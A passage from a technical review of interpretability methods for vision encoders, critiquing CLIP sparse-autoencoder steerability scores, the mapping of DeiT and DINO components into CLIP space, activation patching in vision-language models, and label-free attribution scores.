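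2. Run an image through the image encoder, take the dot product of the image vector with every word's vector, and apply softmax. This gives each word w a probability P_w.
3. Run the same image again with one feature's activation set to a fixed strength on every token, and compute the new probabilities P′_w.
4. Square the change in each word's probability, add up the squares, and average over N images.

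S = (1/N) Σ_images Σ_words (P′_w − P_w)²

The published formula omits the sum over words, but the property that Joseph and colleagues derive from it requires one. Suppose every word starts with a probability near zero, and steering spreads a total probability of 1 equally over n words. Each word then contributes (1/n)², so the score is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. A feature that promotes one word scores 1, and a feature that promotes ten words equally scores 0.1. Without the square, both would score 1. The score's developer gives this reason for squaring in a draft post that shares the paper's title, *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*.

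The score has no sign and counts both losses and gains in probability. If an image starts with all its probability on "dog" and steering moves it all to "dragon", the score is 2.

The score also doesn't depend on what the promoted words mean. A feature scores 0.5 whether it promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally or "sofa" and "couch" equally. Joseph and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, the average distance of the promoted words' vectors from the mean of all word vectors, weighted by probability. They justify it for word vectors spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, but the mean of such vectors is close to zero, so every word is at a distance of about 1 and every feature gets about the same value. The length of the probability-weighted average of the promoted words' vectors would work better. When two words are promoted equally, this length is close to 1 if they are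 synonyms and about 0.71 if their vectors are perpendicular.

### Results

Joseph and colleagues scored 12,000 features from layer 11, the last layer, at a strength of 150, because larger values produced no further change. They called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, and 1,322 features (11%) did. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, with all the probability going to one word, such as "dragon". Two other features, named "tree" and "apache", have similar scores, but the first promotes words for trees while the second spreads probability over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

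Joseph and colleagues also compared features with neurons, which here means the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, not the hidden units of an MLP. A quarter of the features (12,288) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words (11%), and a quarter of the neurons (192) reached about 50 (1%). That is about one word for every 22 features, compared with one for every 4 neurons. The autoencoder therefore offers more ways to steer CLIP, but an individual feature isn't more likely to be useful than a neuron. They acknowledge that similar proportions of features and neurons are steerable.

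The word counts are also uncertain, because the formula for coverage counts features whose score exceeds a second, higher threshold, rather than distinct words. If Joseph and colleagues applied it as written, two features that both promote "dragon" counted as two words.

A steerable feature may respond to something other than the word it promotes. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured steerability differently, by comparing a feature's label with the one-word answer of a vision-language model. Of 65,536 features from a larger CLIP model, 19% were above average on both interpretability and steerability, and another 25% only on steerability.

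### Features with diffuse effects or none

Most features in the sample fell below the threshold. Some barely changed the word probabilities, and others spread probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The feature may have no meaningful effect on CLIP's output.
- It may work only together with other features, in which case setting it alone to an extreme value produces activations unlike any that CLIP normally computes.
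- The list may lack a word for what the feature represents.

The paper's example of a missing word is a feature whose ten most promoted words include "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground". The ten also include "mouse" and "rings", so the feature may not be entirely coherent either.

Measuring how far steering moves the image vector would help separate these explanations. If the vector hardly moves, the feature has little effect, whatever words are in the list. If it moves far without raising any word's score relative to the others, the list may be inadequate or the activations may be too unusual.

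*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), whose word-list method Joseph and colleagues adapted, names each feature after the word whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction. Rao and colleagues asked people to judge the images that activate each feature. The images had less in common when the feature matched its nearest word less closely, which suggests that some features without a good word have no coherent meaning. But other features had consistent images and inaccurate names, as we would expect if the list lacked the right words.

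### The word list

Changing the list can change a feature's label without changing the feature. Rao and colleagues found two features that were both labeled "bridges". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature received a more precise label. When they instead removed "bridges", the labels became "prague" and "lisbon". A steerability score computed with that shorter list could still be high, but the features would appear to promote cities.

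The share of words that features reach depends on the list too. Kulkarni and colleagues matched one set of features to several lists by comparing which images activate each feature. The features covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, 62% of 3,000 common English words and 28% of 20,000 common English words. The number of matched words rose from 1,153 to 5,596 as the share fell. The 11% that Joseph and colleagues report likewise applies to their list of 5,000 words, and we can't compare it with a percentage from another list.

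Synonyms in the word list affect the score. Suppose the list is "sofa", "dog", "tree" and "car", and all four softmax inputs are 0 before steering. Steering raises the input for "sofa" to 6 and leaves the others at 0. We then repeat the calculation with one extra word, either "piano", whose input stays at 0, or "couch", which we assume has the same text vector as "sofa".

| Word list | Probability of "sofa" before | Probability of "sofa" after | Score |
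|---|---|---|---|
| Original four words | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| With "piano" added | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| With "couch" added | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The image vector is the same in all three rows, but adding a synonym reduces the score by more than half. In a list of thousands of words, adding an exact synonym would lower the score from about 1 to about 0.5, and a set of ten exact synonyms would lower it to the threshold of 0.10. Ranking by this score therefore favours features for concepts that have only one word in the list. Summing the probabilities of synonyms before squaring would remove most of this bias, but someone would have to decide which words count as synonyms.

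### The softmax temperature

CLIP's training objective divides each cosine similarity by a temperature before applying softmax. A lower temperature turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01 during training, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026).

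Joseph and colleagues don't specify a temperature for the steerability score. If they scaled the vectors to length 1, the temperature can't have been 1, because no feature could then pass the threshold. Even an image vector with a cosine of 1 with one word and −1 with the other 4,999 would give the first word a probability of only 0.0015.

A less extreme example shows how much the value matters. Suppose an image is equally similar to all 5,000 words before steering, and afterwards has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "dragon" and 0.20 with every other word.

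| Temperature | Probability of "dragon" after steering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.815 | 0.66 |
| 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.0008 |
| 0.07 | 0.0008 | 0.0000004 |

The feature easily passes the threshold at a temperature of 0.01 but misses it by a factor of more than 100 at 0.02. The count of 1,322 steerable features therefore depends on the temperature as well as on the features.

A low temperature reduces the problem with synonyms, because synonyms don't have identical vectors. If the cosine similarity is 0.02 higher for "sofa" than for "couch", a temperature of 0.01 splits the probability 88 to 12, and the score is 0.79 instead of 0.5. The disadvantage is that the word the feature appears to promote then depends largely on a difference of 0.02, which a small change in wording might reverse.

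The score's developer chose softmax because it sharpens the differences between words, but notes in the draft post that one could use the dot products directly. Changes in dot products don't depend on a temperature, and adding a word to the list doesn't alter the changes for the other words. We would still have to subtract the average change over all words, as with centred logits, to remove shifts shared by all words.

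### The prompt template

Joseph and colleagues don't say whether they put each word in their list into a template such as "a photo of a {class}", which would suit "dragon" but not "aviation".

The choice of template can change many individual predictions while barely changing average accuracy. In *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared bare class names with templates on 11 datasets. Templates raised average accuracy from 62.12% to 64.00%, but the predictions for 4.93% of images went from right to wrong. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, accuracy fell from 46.38% to 42.38%.

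Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, varied the wording more systematically. On EuroSAT, relative accuracy was 25% lower with the worse of the short and long templates than with the better one. Replacing "photo" with words such as "image" or "frame" made a 23% difference. On ImageNet, these differences were only 1% and 4%. Newer models can also be sensitive to wording. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports that its model's performance on three datasets collapses with terse templates and recovers with photo templates.

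The best template also doesn't always fit the images. For the ImageNet class "polecat", *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports 84% accuracy with a template about origami and 52% with the next best template, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats.

These results measure accuracy, which changes only when a different class ranks first. The steerability score changes with every shift in probability, so it could be more sensitive to wording. Softmax cancels any amount that a template adds equally to every word's dot product, but the evidence above shows that templates also affect classes unequally. A feature's score should therefore be reported with its range over several templates.

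Another option is to measure movement within the space that the text vectors span. *DEFTS* (2026) provides some support for this, as it found that better templates raised CLIP's accuracy but had much less effect on how well images separated by class after projection onto that space. A score based on the projection should therefore depend less on the template, although it wouldn't show which word a feature promotes.

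### The gap between image and text vectors

The gap vector g is the average image vector minus the average text vector. It measures the modality gap between CLIP's image region and text region. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports that g has length 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B-32, which is large given that the image and text vectors have length 1.

A low training temperature seems to be partly responsible for the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Mager and colleagues trained two encoders with identical starting weights on two altered versions of the same images, and a gap still appeared at low temperatures. In *Cross the Gap*, fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 1 reduced the gap to 0.007, compared with 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01.

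The gap affects a word-based score if steering moves the image vector along it. Suppose a feature shifts the image vector by −βg, towards the text region. The dot product with word w then changes by

−β (g · t_w)

where t_w is the word's text vector. If g · t_w is the same for every word, softmax cancels the shift. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that under certain conditions training leads to a gap with this property, but they find that real models satisfy it only approximately. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of just 0.02 between two words changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 7.4 when β is 1.

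In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved image and text vectors towards each other along g in ViT-B-32, the model that Joseph and colleagues studied. Beyond a certain point, CLIP assigned too many images to a few "hub" classes. A class's −g · t predicted how many images it would gain, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 over ten datasets. A feature that merely pushes images towards the text region could therefore concentrate probability on hub words and look highly steerable. To detect this, we could count how many features promote the same word, or recompute the score after removing the part of the image vector's change that lies along g.

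The gap also makes results less stable. When Chowers and colleagues moved the text vectors closer to the image vectors, classifications became more robust to noise in the text vectors, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Scores from a model with a large gap may therefore depend more on wording. This makes models of different sizes harder to compare, because *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) finds that the gap generally shrinks as either encoder grows.

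Even without a shift along g, an image feature may not point in the same direction as the corresponding word. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) models each concept as having one direction for images and another for text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to learn features that activate only for images or only for text. A fourth possible explanation for diffuse features is therefore that the list contains the right word, but its text vector poorly matches the direction that represents the concept in images.

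### Extreme steering strengths

At a strength of 150, the score may depend very little on the images. Only a normalisation and a projection follow the last layer. If we add a large enough multiple of a feature's direction to the CLS state there, that direction outweighs everything else, and the normalisation cancels any further increase in length. The image vector then approaches the same value for every image, which would explain why strengths above 150 made no difference. The score for last-layer features would then mostly measure which words the feature's direction resembles. Rao and colleagues measure much the same thing without steering any images.

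The result measures what a feature could do if it dominated the representation. A feature that raises the probability of "dragon" from 1% to 2% at its usual activation might still be perfectly steerable at an activation of 150. Scoring each feature at the highest activation it reaches on real images would better reflect its normal influence.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a gentler form of steering that amplifies only the features already active in an image. This keeps co-occurring features together, which avoids one of the problems that Joseph and colleagues raise. But it changes all the active features at once, so it can't score each one separately.

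Ablation tests features at their usual strength. Joseph and colleagues set 495 last-layer features related to written text to zero, which raised accuracy on one benchmark of misleading text from 54% to 79% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. They selected an initial group by comparing activations on images with and without added text, then included other features with similar directions. They did not use the steerability score to select features, so the experiment doesn't show whether features with high scores matter more when CLIP classifies ordinary images.

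## Encoders without text, scored through another model's language

Prompts and word lists work for CLIP because its text and image encoders were trained together. DeiT, Swin and the DINO family have no text encoder, but a researcher can connect them to a model that processes text. One way is to learn a map from their vectors to CLIP's. Another is to attach the image encoder to a language model and measure how an intervention changes the language model's answers.

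### Splitting other transformers into components

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, applied the first approach to DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained on ImageNet labels, and to DINO and DINOv2.

They first had to split each model's final vector into contributions from its components. This is harder than for CLIP, because the architectures differ. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches along the way, and some models average all their final tokens instead of using a CLS token. To avoid deriving a new formula for each model, their algorithm, RepDecompose, uses the computational graph, which is the software's record of every operation in a run. It starts at the final vector z and works backwards:

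1. At an addition, it follows each input separately.
2. At any other linear operation, such as a matrix multiplication or an average, it applies the operation to each piece.
3. At a non-linear operation, it stops and keeps the output as one piece.

The analysis treats layer normalisation as linear, as the CLIP decomposition does. The result is a sum, z = Σ c_i, with one vector c_i per head or MLP. For DeiT and the two DINO models, the analysis keeps separate terms for the 60 heads and 5 MLPs in the last five blocks and combines everything earlier into one extra term. The method measures only direct contributions.

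### One map per component

The vectors c_i are in the encoder's own space, where text has no meaning. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore learn a linear map f_i for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. The maps minimise

L = average over images of [1 − cos(Σ_i f_i(c_i), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ_i ‖f_iᵀ f_i − I‖

The first term is the cosine distance between the mapped sum and CLIP's image vector z_CLIP. The second penalises non-orthogonal maps, which stretch or shrink vectors instead of only rotating or reflecting them. Here I is the identity matrix, and the weight λ was 1/768. Training needs images but no labels or captions.

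Without the penalty, the first term says little about individual components, because it depends only on their sum. Suppose two heads always write the same vector x, and the target is 2x. All of these maps fit perfectly:

| Head 1 multiplied by | Head 2 multiplied by | Head 1 after mapping | Head 2 after mapping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | x | 2x |
| 2 | 0 | 2x | 0 | 2x |
| 5 | −3 | 5x | −3x | 2x |

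The second row makes head 2 look irrelevant, and the third makes it look harmful. Only the first row has no penalty.

Balasubramanian and colleagues derive the penalty from two requirements. The first is that if u is no longer than v, then f_i(u) should be no longer than f_i(v), so that a component's dominant feature stays dominant. The second is that the same should hold when u and v go through different maps, so that a large contribution from one component stays larger than a small one from another. The first requirement implies that vectors of equal length stay equal in length, so each map multiplies all lengths by a constant. Applying the second requirement to the same vector under two maps shows that this constant is the same for every map. Each f_i must therefore be an orthogonal map times a shared constant.

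This preserves the ranking of components by length, but not necessarily their ranking against a particular text. Suppose component 1 writes (3, 0) and component 2 writes (2, 0). If f_1 leaves vectors unchanged and f_2 rotates them by 90 degrees, the results are (3, 0) and (0, 2). The lengths stay the same, but the scores along the direction (1, 0) change from 3 and 2 to 3 and 0. The alignment term discourages arbitrary rotations because the sum has to match CLIP on many images, but it doesn't rule them out.

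We can also see the problem by writing the score of a component against a text vector t as

t · f_i(c_i) = (f_iᵀ t) · c_i

The direction in the encoder's space is f_iᵀ t, which differs between components. Two heads that write identical vectors can therefore receive different scores, although their outputs are indistinguishable to the rest of the network. Class weights, a probe or CLIP's own text vectors avoid this problem because they score every component against the same direction. A single shared map would also avoid it.

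### How well the mapped descriptions agree

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) used a single linear map, but only for a model's final vector. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map, with an added constant, to describe a classifier's features.

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the single map with their method on DeiT, whose class head provides a reference. For each component, they used TextSpan to choose the ten ImageNet classes that best describe its output, first with DeiT's class weights and then with CLIP's text vectors after mapping. The match rate is the share of descriptions that agree exactly.

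| Method | Match rate | Cosine distance to CLIP's vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map per component, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| One map per component, with penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

The full method is the best of the three, but its agreement is low. Fewer than two in ten of its descriptions match what DeiT's own head gives. Two random lists of ten classes out of 1,000 would have a match rate of 0.01, so the maps do carry over information.

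In the published example, DeiT's head links a component to household items and interiors, such as "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet" and "bathtub". The full method also finds "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji" (a Japanese paper screen), but it adds "snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich terrier". Exact matching is strict because it counts "bookstore" in place of "library" as a miss. Some mismatches may also come from differences between CLIP's text vectors and DeiT's class weights rather than from the maps.

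The better-looking cosine distance of 0.17 measures only the sum, which can be exactly right even when the scores for its parts are badly wrong, as the example with two identical heads shows. CLIP's image vectors also lie close together, so even a map that returned the same average vector for every image would have a fairly small distance. For DINO and DINOv2, which need borrowed text most, the comparison with an original class head isn't possible.

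### Scoring components for a feature

Besides descriptions, Balasubramanian and colleagues wanted a number for each pair of component and feature, where a feature is a general property such as colour or location. They defined each feature by a few examples, which for location were "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh".

The score takes three steps:

1. Encode the examples with CLIP's text encoder, and turn the vectors into perpendicular directions b_1, …, b_k that span the same space.
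2. For every image, project the component's mapped contribution and the whole mapped sum onto each direction.
3. Compute the correlation between the two projections across images, and average it over the k directions.

score = (1/k) Σ_j corr(b_j · f_i(c_i), b_j · Σ_m f_m(c_m))

A high score means that the component's contribution rises and falls with the whole representation. The contribution may still be small, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose that on four images the whole representation projects to −3, −1, 1 and 3 along one direction.

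| Component | Contributions on the four images | Correlation | Largest change if replaced by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| B | −3, 1, −1, 3 | 0.8 | 3 |

A ranks first, although replacing B can have 100 times the effect. The score helps find components that carry a feature, but it doesn't measure how much an intervention would change the output.

As a test, Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked the components a second way. For each example text, they correlated a component's cosine similarity to the text with that of CLIP's own image vector. These are the rank correlations between the two orderings of components:

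| Model | Animal | Location | Texture | Shape | Average of seven features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.563 | 0.764 | 0.684 |
| DINO | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.657 | 0.706 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.614 | 0.510 | 0.703 |
| Swin | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.801 |
| MaxViT | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.832 | 0.797 | 0.849 |

The orderings agree fairly well, but both depend on the same learned maps and the same text encoder. If a map turned a texture component towards "forest", both scores would increase.

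Many components encode the same feature, especially in models trained on ImageNet, so the scores don't give each component a single role. In Swin and MaxViT, single components respond only weakly to any feature, but groups of them encode it well. It therefore makes sense to rank components for a feature instead of labelling each one. The rankings also call for caution, because when components overlap this much, the fit can divide credit among them in many ways.

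### Checks outside CLIP's space

Two experiments use the maps only to choose components, then test the choice in the encoder's own space. In the first, Balasubramanian and colleagues summed the original contributions of the components most specific to a feature and searched for images with a similar sum. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the "pattern" components returned leopards, while searching with the "fabric" components returned bags of similar glossy material. The search doesn't use CLIP's vectors, so the specialisation must exist in the encoder. However, the evidence is a set of examples, and they tuned the number of components separately for each image.

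The second experiment, the Waterbirds test, replaced the contributions of ten components in each model with averages. The chosen components had high scores for location but not for birds. Accuracy changed as follows, in per cent.

| Model | Waterbirds on land, before and after | Waterbirds on water, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3, 81.5 | 98.5, 97.1 |
| DINO | 80.0, 91.1 | 98.5, 94.4 |
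| DINOv2 | 96.7, 98.1 | 99.4, 98.9 |
| Swin | 83.4, 87.1 | 98.9, 98.9 |
| MaxViT | 79.6, 81.4 | 95.9, 94.2 |

Accuracy rose where the background was misleading and mostly fell slightly where it was helpful, as we would expect if the components carry information about the background. A comparison with random components would make the result stronger, since averaging ten random heads also helped somewhat in Gandelsman and colleagues' CLIP experiment.

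### Layer ablations

Balasubramanian and colleagues also ran an ablation that needs no text. They replaced the layers' contributions with dataset averages, working from the last layer towards the first, and measured ImageNet accuracy after each step.

Removing only the last few layers reduced accuracy to zero for CLIP and DINOv2. For DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were removed. Removing MaxViT's last four layers barely changed its accuracy. The first few layers contributed little directly in any model.

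The researchers' explanation is that models trained on ImageNet store features useful for its classes redundantly across layers. DINO saw ImageNet images without labels and still behaved like the supervised models, which points to the training images rather than the labels. But DINO and DINOv2 differ in more than their data, and the metric may contribute too. A model tested on the kind of images it trained on may start with a larger lead for the right class, so it could lose as much of that lead as CLIP does and still keep the same top prediction. Tracking the average logit difference alongside accuracy would distinguish a large initial lead from true redundancy.

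### Whose concepts does the map measure?

A map into CLIP's space can add distinctions that the encoder doesn't make. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrate this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* with model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer. They stitched a network trained only on plain coloured images, with one colour per class, into a classifier of greyscale digits, and trained the joining layer on coloured images. The digit classifier scores 99.0% on digits, and the stitched model scored 100% on the coloured images, although none of them contained a digit. The joining layer had learned to send each colour to the region for one digit. Stitching also worked with clustered random noise as the input.

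Suppose an encoder detects grass but not cows, and most cows in the training images stand on grass. A map fitted to CLIP's vectors will tend to send the grass signal partly towards "cow", so components that detect grass would score well on cows. The maps in Balasubramanian and colleagues' method have less freedom than this comparison suggests, because they must match a detailed vector for each image rather than ten classes, and the penalty limits stretching. But a rotation alone can attach the wrong word to a signal. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure of stitching to not accounting for what each model ignores, and the same problem could arise here.

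The map can also lose distinctions that only the encoder makes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Linear probes on the two reached similar ImageNet accuracy (65.8% and 66.4%), but the models organised images differently. Image pairs that were similar only in CLIP's representation tended to share an object type or written text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO's shared colours or style.

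The researchers selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. A single orthogonal map can't match such a pair's similarity in both models, because it preserves the angle between two vectors. To match CLIP, the method has to leave an error or rotate the components differently so that their differences partly cancel. A component that tracks artistic style in DINO may therefore score low on every text, even if DINO relies on style, because CLIP's image vector hardly reflects it.

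Some loss is also unavoidable if the target space is smaller. DeiT-B's vectors have 768 dimensions and the shared space of CLIP ViT-B/16 has 512, so a linear map from the first to the second sends at least 256 dimensions to zero. The map therefore cannot have the exact orthogonality that the theorem requires.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) compared models without making any one of them the standard. They trained one set of features on DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP (a close relative of CLIP). In each training step, the features computed from one model's activations had to reconstruct the activations of all three. Many features, from colours to whole objects, appeared in every model, and these tended to be more important. But DINOv2 also had features that the others lacked. CLIP's text may therefore describe much of what matters in DINOv2,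 but it is most likely to miss the features that only DINOv2 has.

### Attaching a language model

The other way to use language is to build a vision-language model, in which a connector, often a small network, turns the encoder's image-patch vectors into inputs for a language model. The language model produces next-token scores, so we can patch a component of the encoder and measure how the scores for the answer change.

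If the metric M is the logit of one answer minus that of another, a small change δ in the encoder's output changes it by about

ΔM ≈ δ · (Jᵀ g)

where J contains the connector's derivatives and g is the gradient of M with respect to the language model's input. The direction Jᵀ g plays the same role as a difference of class weights. But the encoder determines neither J nor g, and the direction changes with the image and the question.

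In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) used the models' answers to measure the effect of patching activations in the encoders of LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. The images are scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, and the questions ask for the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the point with the largest or smallest value, or the mean position. They ran each model on two plots with the same question, copied encoder activations from the first run into the second at the image patches where either plot has a point, and counted how often the answer changed to the one expected for the first plot.

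At layer 0, copying only the patches with points succeeded every time, for all tasks and models. This mostly confirms that the procedure works, because copying patches before any attention has taken place amounts to replacing the picture. In deeper layers, these patches mattered less relative to the whole layer, while the effect of the other patches stayed stable or grew. Replacing the whole layer worked better than replacing either group alone. Task information therefore seems to spread across the image, as it did in Huang and Chang's counting model.

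This result is harder to interpret for LLaMA-3.2, because its connector passes the language model the outputs of encoder layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31 as well as the final layer. After a patch at layer 20, the language model still receives the original image's features from layers 4, 8 and 16. A weak effect could therefore mean that layer 20 is unimportant, or that the language model relied on those earlier features. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 don't have this problem because they pass on only the final layer.

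### Encoder, connector and language model

A patch that leaves the answer unchanged may still have altered information that the language model failed to use. Tartaglini and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the positions of plotted points from all three encoders with 100% accuracy. But when they asked the models to list the coordinates, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones. In LLaVA-OneVision, the probe's accuracy dropped sharply inside the language model and didn't recover. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute these failures to the transfer from encoder to language model. Giving the models the correct coordinates improved most answers for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, so later reasoning was not the main obstacle.

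The perfect probe score shows that the encoder preserved the positions, but not that it computed them in a form the language model could easily use. For LLaMA-3.2, the probe received the vectors of all 1,601 image tokens side by side, about two million numbers. On a white plot, a probe with all of those vectors can locate a coloured shape just by detecting which patches aren't blank.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. Vision-language models did much worse than a direct readout of their own encoders and often scored close to chance. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector, according to the study's project page, which also reports that the models inherit biases towards particular multiple-choice answers. *Visual Representations inside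 the Language Model* (2025) estimates that performance on an art-style task would rise by 33.3% if models made full use of the visual information they already hold. An encoder head that supplies depth or style information could therefore score near zero if its effect is measured through the model's answers.

The language model can also hide damage to the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested how well CLIP-based models identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens inside the language model and measured how highly the right word ranked. They then blocked attention between the part and the rest of the image.

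| Where attention was blocked | Identification of the part |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | High |
| Language model only | Slightly lower |
| Encoder only | Much closer to the original level than to the level with both blocked |
| Both | Much lower |

The fourth row shows that attention in the encoder matters a great deal for recognising parts when the language model can't make up for it. The third row alone would suggest that it hardly matters. This is self-repair across two models. The compensation was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter models than in the 13-billion-parameter one, so the measured importance of an encoder component may depend on the size of the language model behind it.

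*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example of a score that changes with the language model. The 2026 study attached three encoders to language models and checked whether features in the language model activated at the image positions that contained the matching content. With Gemma-2-2B, localisation accuracy was 0.927 for DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA (another encoder trained without labels) and 0.201 for CLIP. CLIP's score improved noticeably with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. DINOv2 stayed well ahead in every combination, so the order of the encoders was more reliable than their scores.

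Different encoders can also lead to similar answers. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues attached their matched CLIP and DINO models to the same language model, the two scored 41.2% and 41.5% on reasoning questions. But on questions that required reading text, CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0%. An intervention on style features could likewise seem harmless or important depending on the questions.

The choice of score matters here as much as in a classifier. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) copied activations from early layers of Qwen2-VL's encoder to its end and measured the logit of the correct count. Copying from layers 2–4 raised this logit by about 0.65, while copying from later layers lowered it by 0.28 to 0.39. The study infers that the encoder forms its counting features very early. But the difference between the logits of the correct count and a rival count would be better evidence than the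 raw logit.

Tartaglini and colleagues' success rate counts only flips in the answer, so it is as coarse as Joseph's metric. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* measures how much of the log-probability margin between two complete answers a patch restores. It also patches the image tokens after the connector. For bar charts that differ only in one bar's height, patching the tokens around the changed bar top restored 78% to 94% of the margin, compared with 33% to 49% for the unchanged part of the bar.

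Running the same patch before and after the connector would help locate a failure. If a patch at the encoder's last layer has little effect, but inserting the corresponding clean tokens after the connector restores the answer, the problem lies between the two sites. If neither has an effect, the language model may not be using the information. Researchers should also keep the encoder frozen when they attach it to the language model. LLaMA-3.2's developers continued to train its vision encoder during this step, so patches there measure effects in the altered encoder rather than in the original CLIP model.

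## Encoders with no output head, scored by similarity, reference images or training loss

Scores that borrow text from another model depend partly on that model. To avoid this, a researcher has to turn the encoder's own output vector into one number. The vector's coordinates have no assigned meanings, so even the simplest choice, using one coordinate, gives a number that is hard to interpret. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, contrast such a vector with the output of a model that predicts a prostate patient's risk of death with and without treatment. Both of that model's outputs are meaningful, and their difference is the effect of the treatment.

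The coordinates are also partly arbitrary. If we rotate all of an encoder's output vectors in the same way, their lengths, distances and angles stay the same, and a linear classifier with rotated weights makes the same predictions. But a head's effect on any one coordinate can change completely.

Training a model to have meaningful coordinates doesn't reliably make them easy to interpret. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 variational autoencoders (networks that compress an image into a few numbers, or coordinates, and rebuild it) on each of two datasets, using methods meant to make each coordinate track one property. The heat maps for single coordinates were still hard to interpret. As the pressure to separate properties increased, the maps for different coordinates became slightly less alike on handwritten digits (rank correlation −0.15) but more alike on simple shapes (0.43).

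### The label-free score

Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use the inner product with the image's original vector:

g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

Here f is the encoder, x is the original image, which stays fixed, and x′ is any altered version of it. The formula comes from classifiers, where one could average the heat maps for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. For an encoder, each coordinate's weight is its own value on the original image, so inactive coordinates don't count.

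Many attribution methods have a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all pixels add up to the explained number minus a baseline. Applied to g, such a method gives

Σ_i b_i = |f(x)|² − b_0

where b_i is the score of pixel i. For Integrated Gradients, the baseline b_0 is f(x) · f(x_0), where x_0 is the reference image. If f(x) is (3, 4) and a blank reference image has the vector (1, 0), the pixel scores add up to 25 − 3 = 22.

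We can derive a score for each component. If the final vector v is a sum of contributions c_i, with the normalisation held fixed, component i scores v · c_i and the scores add up to |v|². This is a direct effect in which the image's own vector replaces the class weights. It shares a weakness with the raw logit. If the vectors of all images have a large part in common, a component that writes this part will score well on every image. Taking the dot product with v minus the dataset's average vector instead would make such a component's scores average to zero over the dataset.

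To validate the pixel scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar masked the highest-scoring inputs and measured how far the encoder's vector moved. They tested an autoencoder on handwritten digits, another on heartbeat recordings, and a ResNet-18 trained without labels on small photographs. In all three, the vector moved sharply when they masked the first few inputs and more slowly after that. It moved much less when they masked random inputs. Integrated Gradients did best each time. The test is only partly circular, because the scores are based on an inner product and the test measures a distance. But distance has no sign, so the test can't confirm that the scores separate pixels that support the representation from pixels that work against it.

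They also compared encoders trained on images of digits for different tasks: rebuilding an image, removing noise, filling in missing parts and classifying. Heat maps from different encoders correlated at only 0.31 to 0.44, although the metric was the same.

### Cosine, distance and inner product

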